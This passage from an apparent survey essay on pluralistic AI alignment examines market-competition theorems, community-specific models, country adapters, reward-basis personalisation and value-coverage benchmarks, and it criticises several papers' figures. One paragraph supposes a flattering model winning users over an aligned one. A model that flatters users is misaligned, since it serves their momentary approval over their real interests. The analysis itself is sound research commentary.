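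The personalised guarantee needs only what the paper calls Weak Market Alignment. Each provider's utility must split, at least approximately, into a separate part for each user:

Uⱼ ≈ Σ λⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cⱼ

Here Fⱼᵢ is how much provider j likes what user i does, and λⱼᵢ is how much that user matters to the provider. Each user's utility must be close to a non-negative combination of the providers' Fⱼᵢ for that user. This is the original market alignment condition applied to one user at a time. The proof is nearly the same, because a provider can change what it offers one user without affecting the others. Only some of the providers have to meet the condition.

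User i then loses at most 2ε_U + 2ε_Pμᵢ. The first error, ε_U, comes from matching the user with a mix of providers, and the second, ε_P, from splitting the providers' utilities. The multiplier μᵢ is the sum of wⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ over the providers in the mix, so it is large when a user's best-matching providers care little about that user. If the mix is one provider with w = 1 and λ = 0.01, μ is 100, and a splitting error of 0.001 adds 0.2 to the possible loss. The guarantee can therefore be weakest for the small communities that pluralists worry about most.

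The benchmark is also lower than before, because it is what a perfectly aligned provider could achieve with only the information that all the relevant providers share. If one company knows something its rivals don't, the theorem doesn't show that it has any reason to tell the user.

For public models, Collina and colleagues assume Strong Market Alignment, under which each provider's utility is close to a non-negative weighted combination of the users' utilities. The providers in the guessing game violate this assumption, because each gains when one user stays ignorant. If a provider can reveal everything it knows, and this is best for every user, user i loses at most 2ε/λᵢ*, where λᵢ* is the largest weight that any provider gives that user. When providers can't reveal everything, a public model can use the first round to ask who the user is and then respond accordingly. This recovers most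 of the benefit of personalisation if giving up one round makes little difference.

New users can also make existing users worse off in a market of public models. In one example, a single provider fully informs its only user, who gets a utility of 1. A second user then arrives, and the provider would much rather keep that user uninformed, so it stops informing either of them. The first user's utility falls to 2/3. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee whoever joins.

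In tests on OpinionQA, this time with demographic groups as the users, the weak condition was easier to meet than the strong one. A mix of models matched the groups' answers better than the best single model or a plain average. Some groups were consistently harder to match than others. Among ideological groups, for example, "very conservative" respondents had the largest error. The fitting error for the strong condition was 30–40% larger, and the bound multiplies that error by 2/λᵢ*. For the worst-served ideological group, 1/λᵢ* was about 7 with the best single model and more than 10,000 with the worst. Even at 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more models reduced 1/λᵢ* by orders of magnitude.

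This result is awkward for communities that want to control their own AI. The better guarantee applies to assistants that know who the user is, which usually requires an account with a company that keeps personal data. A community that publishes an open model for everyone to inspect is playing the anonymous game, where the conditions are harder to meet.

### When more choice doesn't help

In both papers by Collina and colleagues, a provider can offer any model it likes, but many real companies choose from models that others have built. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that each pick one model from a shared pool. Each user goes to the platform whose model scores highest for that user, and users split evenly between tied platforms. Unlike the providers in the Collina papers, these platforms want market share, weighted by how well they serve the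 users they attract.

The paper's main example has two platforms and two equally large groups of users. At first, the pool contains only models 1 and 2.

| | Score for group A | Score for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Model 3 (added later) | 0.91 | 0.77 |

One platform picks model 1 and attracts group A, and the other picks model 2 and attracts group B. Average welfare is 0.85. When model 3 arrives, the first platform adopts it because it serves group A slightly better than model 1. The second platform earns 0.40 by serving group B with model 2, but it would earn 0.42 by adopting model 3 and attracting half of each group, so it switches too. Average welfare falls to 0.84, because group A gains 0.01 and group B loses 0.03. If the second platform had kept model 2, average welfare would have risen to 0.855, so competition prevented the new model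 from raising welfare.

The loss is small, but it shows how a good general-purpose model can drive out one that serves a particular group better. This doesn't happen in Collina and colleagues' selection game, because providers there can always tailor a model to the user and don't mind which of them gets the credit.

Wei and colleagues also give an example in which a third platform lowers average welfare from 0.2148 to 0.2097, but its figures can't be right. They assign a welfare of 0.1996 to a market offering models 1, 3 and 6, and 0.2148 to one offering only models 3 and 6. The paper defines welfare by the best model available to each user, so adding model 1 can't lower it. A new platform might still harm users by causing existing platforms to change models, but this example doesn't show that. Wei and colleagues do prove that a new platform does no harm if the existing ones have no reason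 to respond.

The paper also overstates how easily a dominant group can lead every platform to the same model. Suppose 70% of users score the mainstream model at 1.0 and an alternative at 0.9, while the other 30% have the opposite preference. According to the paper's formula, no platform gains by switching away from the mainstream model, however many platforms there are. That is correct for two platforms. With ten, each earns only 0.097 by sharing the whole market, while a platform that switched to the alternative would attract all of the minority and earn 0.30. One of the better arguments for having many providers is therefore that it can make a neglected group worth serving.

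The paper's simulations fit this more hopeful view. Wei and colleagues made five image generators by fitting different adapters to one base model, and defined six groups of users who preferred pictures of different things, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. Welfare and diversity rose as the number of platforms grew from one to six, though welfare never reached the best possible level. Adding a model to the pool increased diversity only when the new model was different enough. When Wei and colleagues added another generator trained on cats and dogs, the platforms converged on it.

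They also ran a version with four open language models, using scores for coding, mathematics and following instructions. With five groups of users of equal size, all three platforms chose the same model. This did no harm, because that model scored highest for every group. None of these simulations involved moral or political values, where one model is much less likely to be best for everyone.

### What the guarantees ask of users and companies

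The theorems by Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows how each model behaves before choosing one. A trial period or other people's experience could give her some idea. But the provider must also keep providing the model it offered. Otherwise it could attract her with an excellent model and replace it with a worse one once she depended on it. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that retraining is expensive and a released model's weights stay fixed. They accept that it will fit less well as AI agents remember more and change over time, and that such agents may need a different theory.

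The guarantees also apply only in equilibrium, and Collina and colleagues admit that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. In their own game, an equilibrium exists whenever full disclosure is possible, because if two providers both tell the user everything, no single provider can change the outcome. It is less clear that real companies would reach that equilibrium. Wei and colleagues describe a market that never settles, because three models beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors and each platform keeps switching to the model that beats its rival's.

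Companies might also learn not to compete. Both providers in the guessing game earned twice as much when neither revealed anything. The theorem rules out this outcome with personalised models because each provider could gain by revealing something. But providers in the game commit only once, whereas companies that release new models every few months could punish a rival for starting a contest that leaves them all worse off.

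Most importantly, users have to recognise what serves them. Suppose an aligned model would give a user a utility of 0.9, but she values it at only 0.7 because it often tells her things she doesn't want to hear. A flattering model gives her 0.6, but she values it at 0.8. She stays with the flattering model, so a provider can't win her over by switching to the aligned one. The proof fails at that step, and competition then rewards whatever looks helpful. A doctor can eventually check whether her patients recovered, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a relative may never find out which advice was better by their own standards.

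Even a market that met all these conditions would not resolve some disagreements. In the game with many users, each user's utility depends only on their own action and the state of the world, but people who disagree about car-free streets also care what others do. A market could give each resident an adviser that reflects their values, but the city would still need some way to choose a single policy.

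## Whether the values sit in the separable parts

Advocates of divided designs want each community to have its own part of the system. That part is useful only if it encodes the community's values and changing it changes the answers. But much of every answer comes from shared components, and several of these also involve value choices.

A separable part has to be identifiable, replaceable and under its own community's control. The designs differ a good deal in how well they meet these conditions.

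| Design | A community's own part | Is it separable? | Value choices made elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | A community model | Yes, if the community trains it and the operator agrees to connect it | The base model summarises or picks comments; the operator sets the weights |
| CuMA | None, since 65 countries share eight adapters | No | The router picks the adapters; the base model does the rest |
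| MOSAIC | The control tokens for a rule | Easy to identify and remove, but the operator controls them | The operator decides whose rule applies |
| Jury | A juror's weights or reward model | Easy to identify and replace; control depends on who picks the jurors | The reward bases, the voting rule and the candidate answers |
| Market | A whole assistant | Yes, if the community runs the provider | Any base model that several providers share |

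The base model is the hardest component to bypass. Ghosh and colleagues note that developers can set a chatbot's character through a single, centrally written document, which companies often call a constitution or model spec. When the base model writes the final answer, that character shapes whatever a community contributes.

Even a part that passes the test may have little effect on the answers. Checking this requires measuring what happens to a community's contribution, or changing the part and seeing what else changes.

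### How much of a comment reaches the answer

*Modular Pluralism* directly checks its Overton answers, using an entailment model to test whether each community model's comment implies at least one sentence of the base model's response. On average, 51.2% of comments did. The base model must have added 33.8% of the response sentences itself, because none of the comments implied them.

The 51.2% figure overstates coverage in one way, because a comment that makes three arguments counts as covered even if only one of them survives. It may also understate coverage, because an entailment model can miss a fair paraphrase. It is probably best read as "roughly half."

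The losses don't seem to depend on political leaning, since the researchers found no significant difference between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning comments. Comments from the models trained on social media came through more often than those from the models trained on news (57.7% against 44.7%), which the researchers suggest may be because views on social media are more unusual. The lack of a significant political difference is reassuring as far as American politics goes, but the check didn't include the communities whose views are most likely to conflict with a base model's defaults, such as a strict religious group.

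Some of the base model's additions are probably harmless remarks, for example that a question is difficult. Others express values, such as the objection to euthanasia in the injured-animal example. This objection made the answer more pluralistic, but no community had contributed it, and none could correct or withdraw it. The stronger base models covered more of the comments and also added more content of their own, so a better base model may follow the communities more closely without having less influence on the answer.

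### Adding and replacing community models

If the community models carry the values, adding one should move the answers towards its community and leave alignment with other communities roughly unchanged. The researchers tested this by training two extra models, one on descriptions of Asian cultural norms and one on descriptions of African norms, and adding each separately to the original six. The Asian model reduced the distance to opinion in Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and the African model reduced the distance to opinion in Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Alignment with unrelated countries held steady.

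These gains are small, since distances in these experiments were mostly around 0.3 and a fall of 5–7% is only 0.015 to 0.02. Still, the pattern is decent evidence that the added models carry something specific. Averaging in a seventh answer can bring a result closer to survey data just by spreading out the probability, but that would probably have helped the unrelated countries too.

The stability of the other countries' results is less impressive, because equal weighting guarantees much of it. A seventh model gets one-seventh of the weight, so it can move the combined distribution at most one-seventh of the way from the old average to its own. Adding it also cuts each existing model's share from 16.7% to 14.3%. Each new community therefore dilutes the influence of the others, so even this design isn't perfectly separable.

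The researchers also replaced the six political models with cultural ones, one for each continent, and then tried both sets together. The table gives the results with ChatGPT as the base model.

| Test | Political models | Cultural models | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value coverage (higher is better) | 29.0% | 25.8% | 37.8% |
| Accuracy when steering towards a value (higher is better) | 73.0% | 60.5% | 78.3% |
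| Distance from the target in moral cases (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| Distance from national opinion (lower is better) | 0.316 | 0.322 | 0.300 |

On their own, models of the world's cultures matched opinion around the world slightly less well than models trained on American political media, although they ought to match it better. The same happened with Llama 2 13B, where the distance from world opinion rose from 0.299 to 0.319, and only the combined pool reduced it, to 0.277. The ChatGPT results are more reliable, because the paper reports Llama's original value coverage in this experiment as 15.0%, about half of what it reports for the same model elsewhere.

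One explanation is that a model can learn a continent's customs without learning its opinions. Another is that the particular values in the community models matter less than having a varied set of comments. The success of the combined pool doesn't show which explanation is right, because that pool was also larger. More comments give the base model more values to mention and more options to choose from when steering. A mixed pool of only six models would have been a fairer comparison.

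The paper also reports that cultural models hurt performance on surveys of Americans, as one would expect if the parts carry the values. But its table treats lower numbers as better for this task, while the main results report accuracy, where higher is better, so it is hard to tell from the figures which pool did best.

### Country adapters that end up alike

An adapter works inside the base model, so its contribution doesn't depend on a summary. *PLURAL* shows that an adapter can lose its distinctiveness in other ways. The researchers had language models turn answers from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the respondent's values and one that doesn't. They then trained separate adapters for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and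 worse answers without a separate reward model.

GPT-5 Mini then scored the replies to 900 other dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and acceptance of hierarchy, using a scale from 1 to 7. The real scores for each country came from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,000 managers in 62 societies.

All five adapters brought the model closer to their countries, reducing the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. But the adapted models differ from each other much less than the countries do, by an average of 0.089 points per dimension compared with 0.494, so the adapters kept about 18% of the real variation between countries. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on the better replies, kept 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

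The Indian adapter reduced the error from 1.304 to 0.943, so it must have moved the model by at least 0.36 points per dimension. Since the five adapted models differ from one another by only 0.089 on average, most of that movement was probably common to all of them. The Indian adapter may mostly produce a general shift away from the base model's defaults, with a smaller shift specific to India. Swapping it for the Japanese adapter would be easy but might not change the answers much.

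In a blind comparison with the original model, evaluators judged the adapted model's answers more typical of their country's values 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The Brazilian figure could be chance. Evaluators also didn't compare their country's adapter with another country's, so a shift common to all five countries could have produced much of this result.

Most of the compression seems to happen during training. A simple classifier identified which of the five countries a respondent came from with 89.4% accuracy using the original survey answers and 78.0% using the synthetic replies (chance is 20%). The scoring may add to the compression if GPT-5 Mini gives middling scores to quite different answers. But supervised fine-tuning kept more of the variation under the same judge, so the training method matters.

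The adapters hardly changed the model's position on gender equality. *PLURAL* suggests that the base model's safety norms may be responsible, because matching some countries' views more closely could mean endorsing unequal rights to work. Many people would welcome this result, but if the explanation is right, the company that trained the base model has more influence over this value than any community with an adapter.

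### When a model acquires its values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. To track the models' values during training, they repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came early, during supervised fine-tuning. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, made it 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral stance on immigration. Nearly all of that shift happened in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, made it 15 points more supportive of immigration. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views. But 72.3%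 of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, and the models picked up these tendencies.

Later training on two standard preference datasets usually changed the models' stances much less, although one method made a model 27 points more supportive on climate change. The better and worse answers in these datasets tend to differ in style but hardly in values, so Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When they rewarded support for immigration, which the model already leaned towards, DPO increased it by 53 points. When they rewarded opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it. PPO, the older reinforcement learning method behind much of RLHF, barely changed the model's stance in either direction.

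This fits the *PLURAL* results. DPO keeps a model close to its starting point, so it strengthens existing leanings more easily than it reverses them. A community whose values differ sharply from the base model's would probably do better to start with supervised fine-tuning on its own examples. That is mildly encouraging, because a community can write such examples without running a large preference study.

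The community models in *Modular Pluralism* may not fully separate one community's values from another's. They all started from a version of Mistral that had already been trained to follow instructions, so they may share whatever stances that training instilled. Replacing one community model with another would leave any such stances in place. Bhatia and colleagues didn't study pretraining, and they adjusted all the weights instead of training adapters, so their results don't show how much of a model's outlook is already there before post-training or how far a small adapter can change it.

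### What a fixed set of reward bases leaves out

Juries avoid some of these problems because jurors judge finished answers. But a jury built on shared reward bases, like Freedman's, is limited by those bases. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of weighted sum. It learns the bases from existing users and keeps them fixed when someone new arrives, so it can represent the new user's preferences only as a weighted sum of those bases.

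Suppose the existing users disagreed only about cost and convenience, so the system learned a basis for each. Now a religious community compares two plans for car-free streets. Both score 3 for cost and 2 for convenience, but only one keeps the road to the community's place of worship open on holy days. The system values both plans at 3w₁ + 2w₂, whatever the community's weights w₁ and w₂ are. It therefore predicts exactly a 50% chance that the community prefers the plan with the open road, however many more comparisons the community makes.

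A partial match can be worse. If the plan with the open road is also slightly cheaper, the system will attribute the community's choice to concern about cost, and nothing in the juror's weights would reveal the mistake. Later it may recommend an even cheaper plan that closes the road on holy days.

The limit comes from compression. In the version that Bose and colleagues tested, an existing reward model represents each answer as 4,096 numbers, and the bases reduce these to a handful of scores. Training did nothing to preserve distinctions that didn't help predict the original users' choices. A community with complete control of its own weights may therefore still be unable to express a value that depends on one of those distinctions.

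Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, works in much the same way, and they say it can adapt to people whose preferences are absent from the training data. In their main test, simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible users. After ten comparisons from a new user, the system predicted that user's choices correctly about 70% of the time. But the new users cared about the same 13 features as the old ones. The test shows that the method can handle new combinations of known concerns, which is useful, but not that it can handle a concern no earlier user had.

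The same experiments show that personalisation depends heavily on the original data. When the features came from a model trained without information about which rater made each choice, adapting the weights gave no improvement over a model with no personalisation. Barreto and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap between the error in training and the error on the whole population. Part of this bound goes to zero only as the number of raters grows, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is therefore tightest when each one comes from a newly drawn rater.

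The signs of the weights matter too. *LoRe* requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so with a single basis everyone has the same preferences. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on simulated people with opposed tastes. With one basis, *LoRe* predicted 50.9% of choices correctly, about chance, while a version that allowed negative weights got 89.0%. *LoRe* caught up with two bases, since one could reward what the other penalised. This restriction is therefore easy to fix, and Freedman's jury design already allows negative weights.

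Even with suitable bases, the weights may not capture much about individuals. Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part, and fitted them to real choices from PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, the full model was about three percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, but removing the personal part changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The method can find differences when they are strong enough. After the researchers planted opposed preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They stress that real people's preferences may be weaker than the planted ones, or that the model may represent them differently. If the personal weights carry no information, though, jurors who differ only in those weights would vote almost alike.

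Jury Learning did much better at predicting individuals' toxicity ratings. Some of its advantage may come from learning how strict each rater is. Strictness affects a rating but cancels out when the same person compares two answers.

Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the code released with *LoRe*. The code left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers but not the preferred ones, so the model could recognise the preferred answer by its punctuation. After they corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. The bases had learned formatting instead of preferences.

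An operator can add bases later without changing existing jurors' scores, as long as those jurors have a weight of zero on the new basis. A community could therefore, in principle, bring its own basis as a separable part. Barreto and colleagues mention the ease of adding hand-made features as an advantage of this kind of model. The community would still need a way to score answers on its basis, and the operator would have to accept it.

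### The case for diversity at every level

Because so many value choices remain in shared components, some critics want to diversify those components as well. In *Model Plurality*, Lu and Van Kleek (2024) argue that pluralistic AI needs diversity in data, architecture, training methods and the wider ecosystem of models. They worry that similar models will reinforce arbitrary biases and lead people to think in more similar basic categories. They also want AI to leave room for new values to emerge, which a fixed set of reward bases can't do.

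By this standard, *Modular Pluralism* is diverse mainly in its data. Its community models learned from different texts, but they share Mistral's weights, architecture and training method, and a single base model writes up their comments. Evidence from *PLURAL* and *Value Drifts* supports Lu and Van Kleek's suspicion that such shared components matter.

Their position paper offers arguments instead of experiments. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) provides some related evidence. A model that trains on its own outputs tends to get worse, and many people fear that widespread use of AI could narrow human knowledge in a similar way. Hodel and West divided the training data among an increasing number of models and found that a more diverse ecosystem reduced the problem. Their evidence is about knowledge, though, and a population of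 models could preserve knowledge well while sharing the same values.

Yuk Hui's idea of technodiversity is more demanding still. If it requires technological paths that grow out of different cosmologies, even completely separate systems might not qualify, because every community could build the same kind of neural network and train it to predict the next word. It is hard to say what an AI model based on another cosmology would look like, so for now the idea works better as a criticism of the whole field than as a way to choose between designs.

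Separate ownership doesn't guarantee different values either, because a community that owns every component can still inherit someone else's outlook through its training data. *PLURAL* cites earlier research which found that regional models, built for local languages, often write them fluently but still reflect American values.

Mushkani offers a more practical standard by separating outcome pluralism, which concerns the variety of a system's outputs, from procedural pluralism, which concerns who has authority over its categories, evidence and rules. Any AI system has to simplify, and Mushkani accepts this if the developers limit the system's scope, explain their choices, keep a record of dissent and let the people affected demand revisions. One of Mushkani's cases is a project on how inclusive streets feel. It collected ratings for 60 locations and applied the resulting model to about 45,000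 street images, so whoever defined "inclusive" at the start greatly influenced the final map.

This standard seems more useful than requiring diversity at every level. A jury could come much closer to meeting it by letting communities demand a new reward basis, and *Modular Pluralism* could do so by letting them challenge the weights and the summaries. Neither change would require a new architecture.

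### What partial control is worth

Defenders of modular designs can accept most of these criticisms, because they only need to show that having its own part gives a community more control than it has today, and most communities have almost none. A community that can't retrain a closed model can still decide what goes into its own part and correct it later. Even if only half of its comments reach the final answer, it has more influence than it could count on before.

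This argument is strongest when people can read a community's contribution. An operator could show the community model's comments beside the base model's summary, so that the community could see what was left out and complain. Nobody can read an adapter's contribution like this, and a juror's weights can express only what the reward bases allow. The case for partial control is therefore stronger for community models than for adapters or juries, even if adapters turn out to change the answers more.

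A community's representation also depends on the operator's consent. *Modular Pluralism* warns that hateful fringe communities might want representation too, and that a badly chosen pool of models could reinforce stereotypes, so operators should check the models they connect. This is sensible, but an operator could use the same power to exclude a community that was merely inconvenient.

A weak part can also do some harm. If a company advertises an "Indian" version of its chatbot, users may take its answers as India's view even though the adapter preserves little of what distinguishes India from other countries. A community could ask the operator to run the same questions with and without the community's part and publish the difference. Modular designs make this comparison easy, since the rest of the system keeps working without that part. Removing one community's ratings from a model trained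 on pooled preferences generally means training it again.

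## Whether community models beat simple prompting

A community has little reason to train its own model if adding one sentence to the prompt works just as well. In the 2024 experiments, Modular Pluralism usually did better than the added sentence. In later tests, the added sentence mostly did better, except when the goal was to match the spread of opinion in a population.

### Community models on health questions

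In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) assembled 18,846 questions on health topics that divide people, such as vaccination, abortion and organ donation. They selected the questions from existing collections, including some used in the 2024 experiments. They tested eight base models, before and after alignment, with the original six community models trained on political news and social media.

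Simple prompting used a short instruction, which for Overton answers was "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives for the following instruction." The table shows the results for the aligned version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo).

| Test | Unassisted | Pluralism prompt | Community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value coverage (higher is better) | 26.70% | 32.22% | 18.06% |
| Accuracy when steering towards a value (higher is better) | 65.60% | 69.79% | 47.00% |
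| Accuracy on a group's survey answers (higher is better) | 54.46% | 58.62% | 48.70% |
| Distance from national polls (lower is better) | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.274 |
| Distance from the target in moral cases (lower is better) | 0.262 | 0.193 | 0.214 |

The prompt achieved higher coverage than community models in 14 of 16 comparisons. It won all eight with aligned models, which are the ones people normally use, averaging 30.5% against 20.1%. According to the paper, both the prompt and the unassisted model achieved higher coverage than community models in every case, but its table has exceptions. With aligned Llama 3 8B, community models beat the unassisted model (24.5% against 18.9%), though not the prompt. With the unaligned versions of Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT, they beat both.

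In the steering results for the three-way value task, four aligned models were right more than 65% of the time without help, but only 42% to 58% of the time with community models. The clearest improvement was for Llama 2 13B, which rose from 19.8% to 35.1%, roughly what random guessing would give. Community models seem to help on this task mainly when the base model can't do it.

Community models did much better on the distributional goal. With aligned models, they came closer to the target than the unassisted model in 15 of 16 comparisons and closer than the prompt in ten. But, as in the 2024 experiments, averaging overconfident answers may explain much of this. Community models raised the entropy of aligned ChatGPT's answers from 0.32 to 1.06, and in 14 of 16 comparisons the unaligned version of the same base model was closer to the target even unassisted. Community models may therefore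 be restoring some of the spread in answers that alignment removed, without adding much information about anyone's opinions.

### Personas in place of community models

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* uses generated personas instead of training community models. Its system, EthosAgents, prompts DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to generate six contrasting personas for each situation. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who reasons as a utilitarian and feels a duty to reduce harm to the population. A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes a comment of about 180 words for each persona. The base model then uses the comments as it does in Modular Pluralism.

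Both systems ran on the original test data, with Llama 2 13B as the base model. Personas raised coverage from 22.22% to 30.03% and steering accuracy from 34.47% to 37.70%, and reduced the distance to the target distributions from 0.56 to 0.38.

Those gains depend on a surprisingly weak rerun of Modular Pluralism. The 2024 paper reported 29.4% coverage for the same base model on almost exactly the same situations, which would leave the personas with hardly any advantage. It also reported a distance of about 0.30 from world opinion, although the rerun used only the first 1,000 distributional cases. It is unclear whether the original result was unusually good or the rerun went wrong. The comparison also favours EthosAgents because it used a much stronger model to write its personas than any of the community models.

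On the health questions, personas achieved higher coverage than community models with all seven base models tested. But Gemma-7B scored higher unassisted than with personas (38.60% to 30.17%), and so did ChatGPT (26.70% to 21.14%). The paper leaves out the pluralism prompt, which scored higher than personas with four of the seven models in Shetty and colleagues' tests. Personas also matched national polls better, but community models were closer to the target on the moral cases with all seven base models.

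EthosAgents also seems well suited to the test, because its instructions for each comment call for two or three core moral values and any relevant rights or duties, and the benchmark's checklist consists of values, rights and duties. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, one persona raised coverage from 32.4% to 38.0% and six raised it to 44.3%, so nearly half of the gain needed only one perspective. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-14B, coverage is 42.73% in one table and 25.50% in another, apparently for the same set-up. If the lower figure is correct, the personas did worse than the unassisted model.

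### Steering towards values from inside

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, generate the comments by changing a model's internal state as it writes. They start with 31 values, including security, karma, fairness and utilitarianism. For each value, they collect pairs of texts that describe the same scenario but take opposite stances on the value. The differences in the model's internal state between the two stances give a direction, v, associated with the value. The system then adds a multiple of that direction to the model's internal state, h, at each of its middle layers:

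ĥ = h + λv

A larger λ pushes the model harder towards the value. For each input, the system uses the smallest λ that makes a simple classifier confident that the value is present. An entailment model selects the six values most relevant to the question. Llama 3 8B then writes one comment for each value while steered towards it, and the base model combines the comments.

The next table puts VISPA's coverage on the health questions beside the earlier results for the same aligned models.

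| Base model | Unassisted | Pluralism prompt | Community models | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.1% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
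| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

VISPA beats the pluralism prompt on all seven models, though by only two to three points on five of them. This result is the best evidence that collecting separate comments can be worth the effort. Ghosh and colleagues cite Modular Pluralism as one of the systems showing that pluralistic outputs are technically achievable, but VISPA supports that claim better.

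It supports the idea of community control less, because VISPA's parts are values that no community owns. The selection also heavily favours some values. For Overton answers, "harmfulness" was among the six chosen values in 66% of cases, and ubuntu, an African ethic that emphasises community, in 0.7%. If every value had been chosen equally often, each would have appeared in 19% of cases.

Choosing relevant values also improved coverage only slightly. Across the six base models in that comparison, average coverage was 36.7% with the six most relevant values and 34.7% with six values chosen at random. Random directions that corresponded to no value did far worse, so it does matter that the steering uses actual values. But since random values did nearly as well as relevant ones, high coverage is weak evidence that an answer includes the views that belong in it.

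Zheng and colleagues also tested the original community models with two newer base models. With Gemma 3 12B, community models reduced coverage from 32.4% to 19.7% and accuracy in steering towards a value from 72.5% to 46.2%. With Qwen3-8B, they raised coverage slightly, from 23.0% to 25.6%, but reduced steering accuracy from 57.1% to 40.4%. The community models brought both base models closer to national polls and to the targets in moral cases, as they had with the older base models.

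These three papers are independent of the team that built Modular Pluralism, but all three share two authors, and the later two reuse scores from the first, so they are closer to one extended test than to three separate replications.

### Whether a community model represents its community

None of these tests checks whether a community model gives the answers its community would give. Modular Pluralism assumes that it does, which Jo (2026) calls a "strong and difficult-to-test assumption" in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*.

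A close match with a whole population doesn't show that each community model represents its own group accurately, because errors about different groups can cancel out. Testing each model separately would reveal these errors, but the testers would need to know which group the model represents. A model trained on left-leaning news could represent the journalists, the readers or left-leaning voters in general, and these groups may well disagree.

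Reddit communities are easier to define, and *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses them for a partial test with 12,149 cases from 6,919 communities. In the main task, a model reads a profile of a community, a post and about four replies, then chooses the reply that the community preferred, judging by its votes. Lin and Wei tested 17 models with prompting alone. DeepSeek-V3 did best, choosing correctly 40.3% of the time, and GPT-4o scored 38.6%. Guessing would score about 25%. Accuracy was lower for smaller communities, which are the most likely to want their own model.

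Prompting clearly has limits too, but the voting test doesn't isolate values, because people vote for replies that are funny or early as well as replies they agree with. In another task, models had to identify a community from its pattern of votes. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the votes and left only the text, so it was mostly recognising what the community talks about.

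Lin and Wei then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on community preferences. The trained model predicted individuals' answers to social surveys better than the same model given a demographic profile. This result supports training over prompting, but it doesn't support giving each community its own model, because one model learned all the communities at once. They didn't test Modular Pluralism, though their benchmark would be a good place to start.

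Jo avoids the assumption by training directly on the answers people gave. Before fine-tuning, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an average earth mover's distance of 0.22 from real answers to American political surveys. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. Adjusting only the model's temperature, which makes all its answers more or less spread out, reduced the average to 0.17. This was more than half of the improvement, and it required no information about particular groups. The tests of community models should have included a comparison with temperature adjustment.

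Jo's fine-tuning on answers from the game show *Family Feud* also reduced the model's creative ability, which is a reason to confine such training to a removable part. CuMA's adapters, which also learned from survey answers, beat persona prompting. The case for training therefore looks stronger when the data record what people prefer than when they are only text that a community reads or writes, as in Modular Pluralism.

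### What value coverage rewards

Most of the evidence against community models comes from value coverage, which is a flawed measure. For example, one of the health situations is "donating a kidney when i have only one". The prompted answer covers more of the listed values than the answer written with community models because it mentions altruism, access to healthcare, and cultural and religious beliefs, but neither answer plainly states that the donor would be left without a kidney.

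Longer answers also have an advantage, because the entailment model checks each sentence separately, so every extra sentence is another chance to match a value. Aligned models wrote an average of 13.2 sentences with the pluralism prompt and 8.5 with community models. Shetty and colleagues noticed this problem, and also found that a summary that packs several arguments into one sentence can get less credit for them.

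Dividing coverage by the number of sentences reverses the result for six of the eight models. For ChatGPT, community models covered 3.5 percentage points per sentence, compared with 2.8 for the prompt. This correction favors short answers too much, since the first few sentences usually cover the most obvious values, but it does show how much the ranking depends on length.

High coverage doesn't guarantee readable comments. A variant of VISPA that estimated the value directions differently raised Gemma-7B's coverage from 43.8% to 62.2%, but about 6.8% of its comments across all experiments were gibberish, compared with 0.7% for the standard version.

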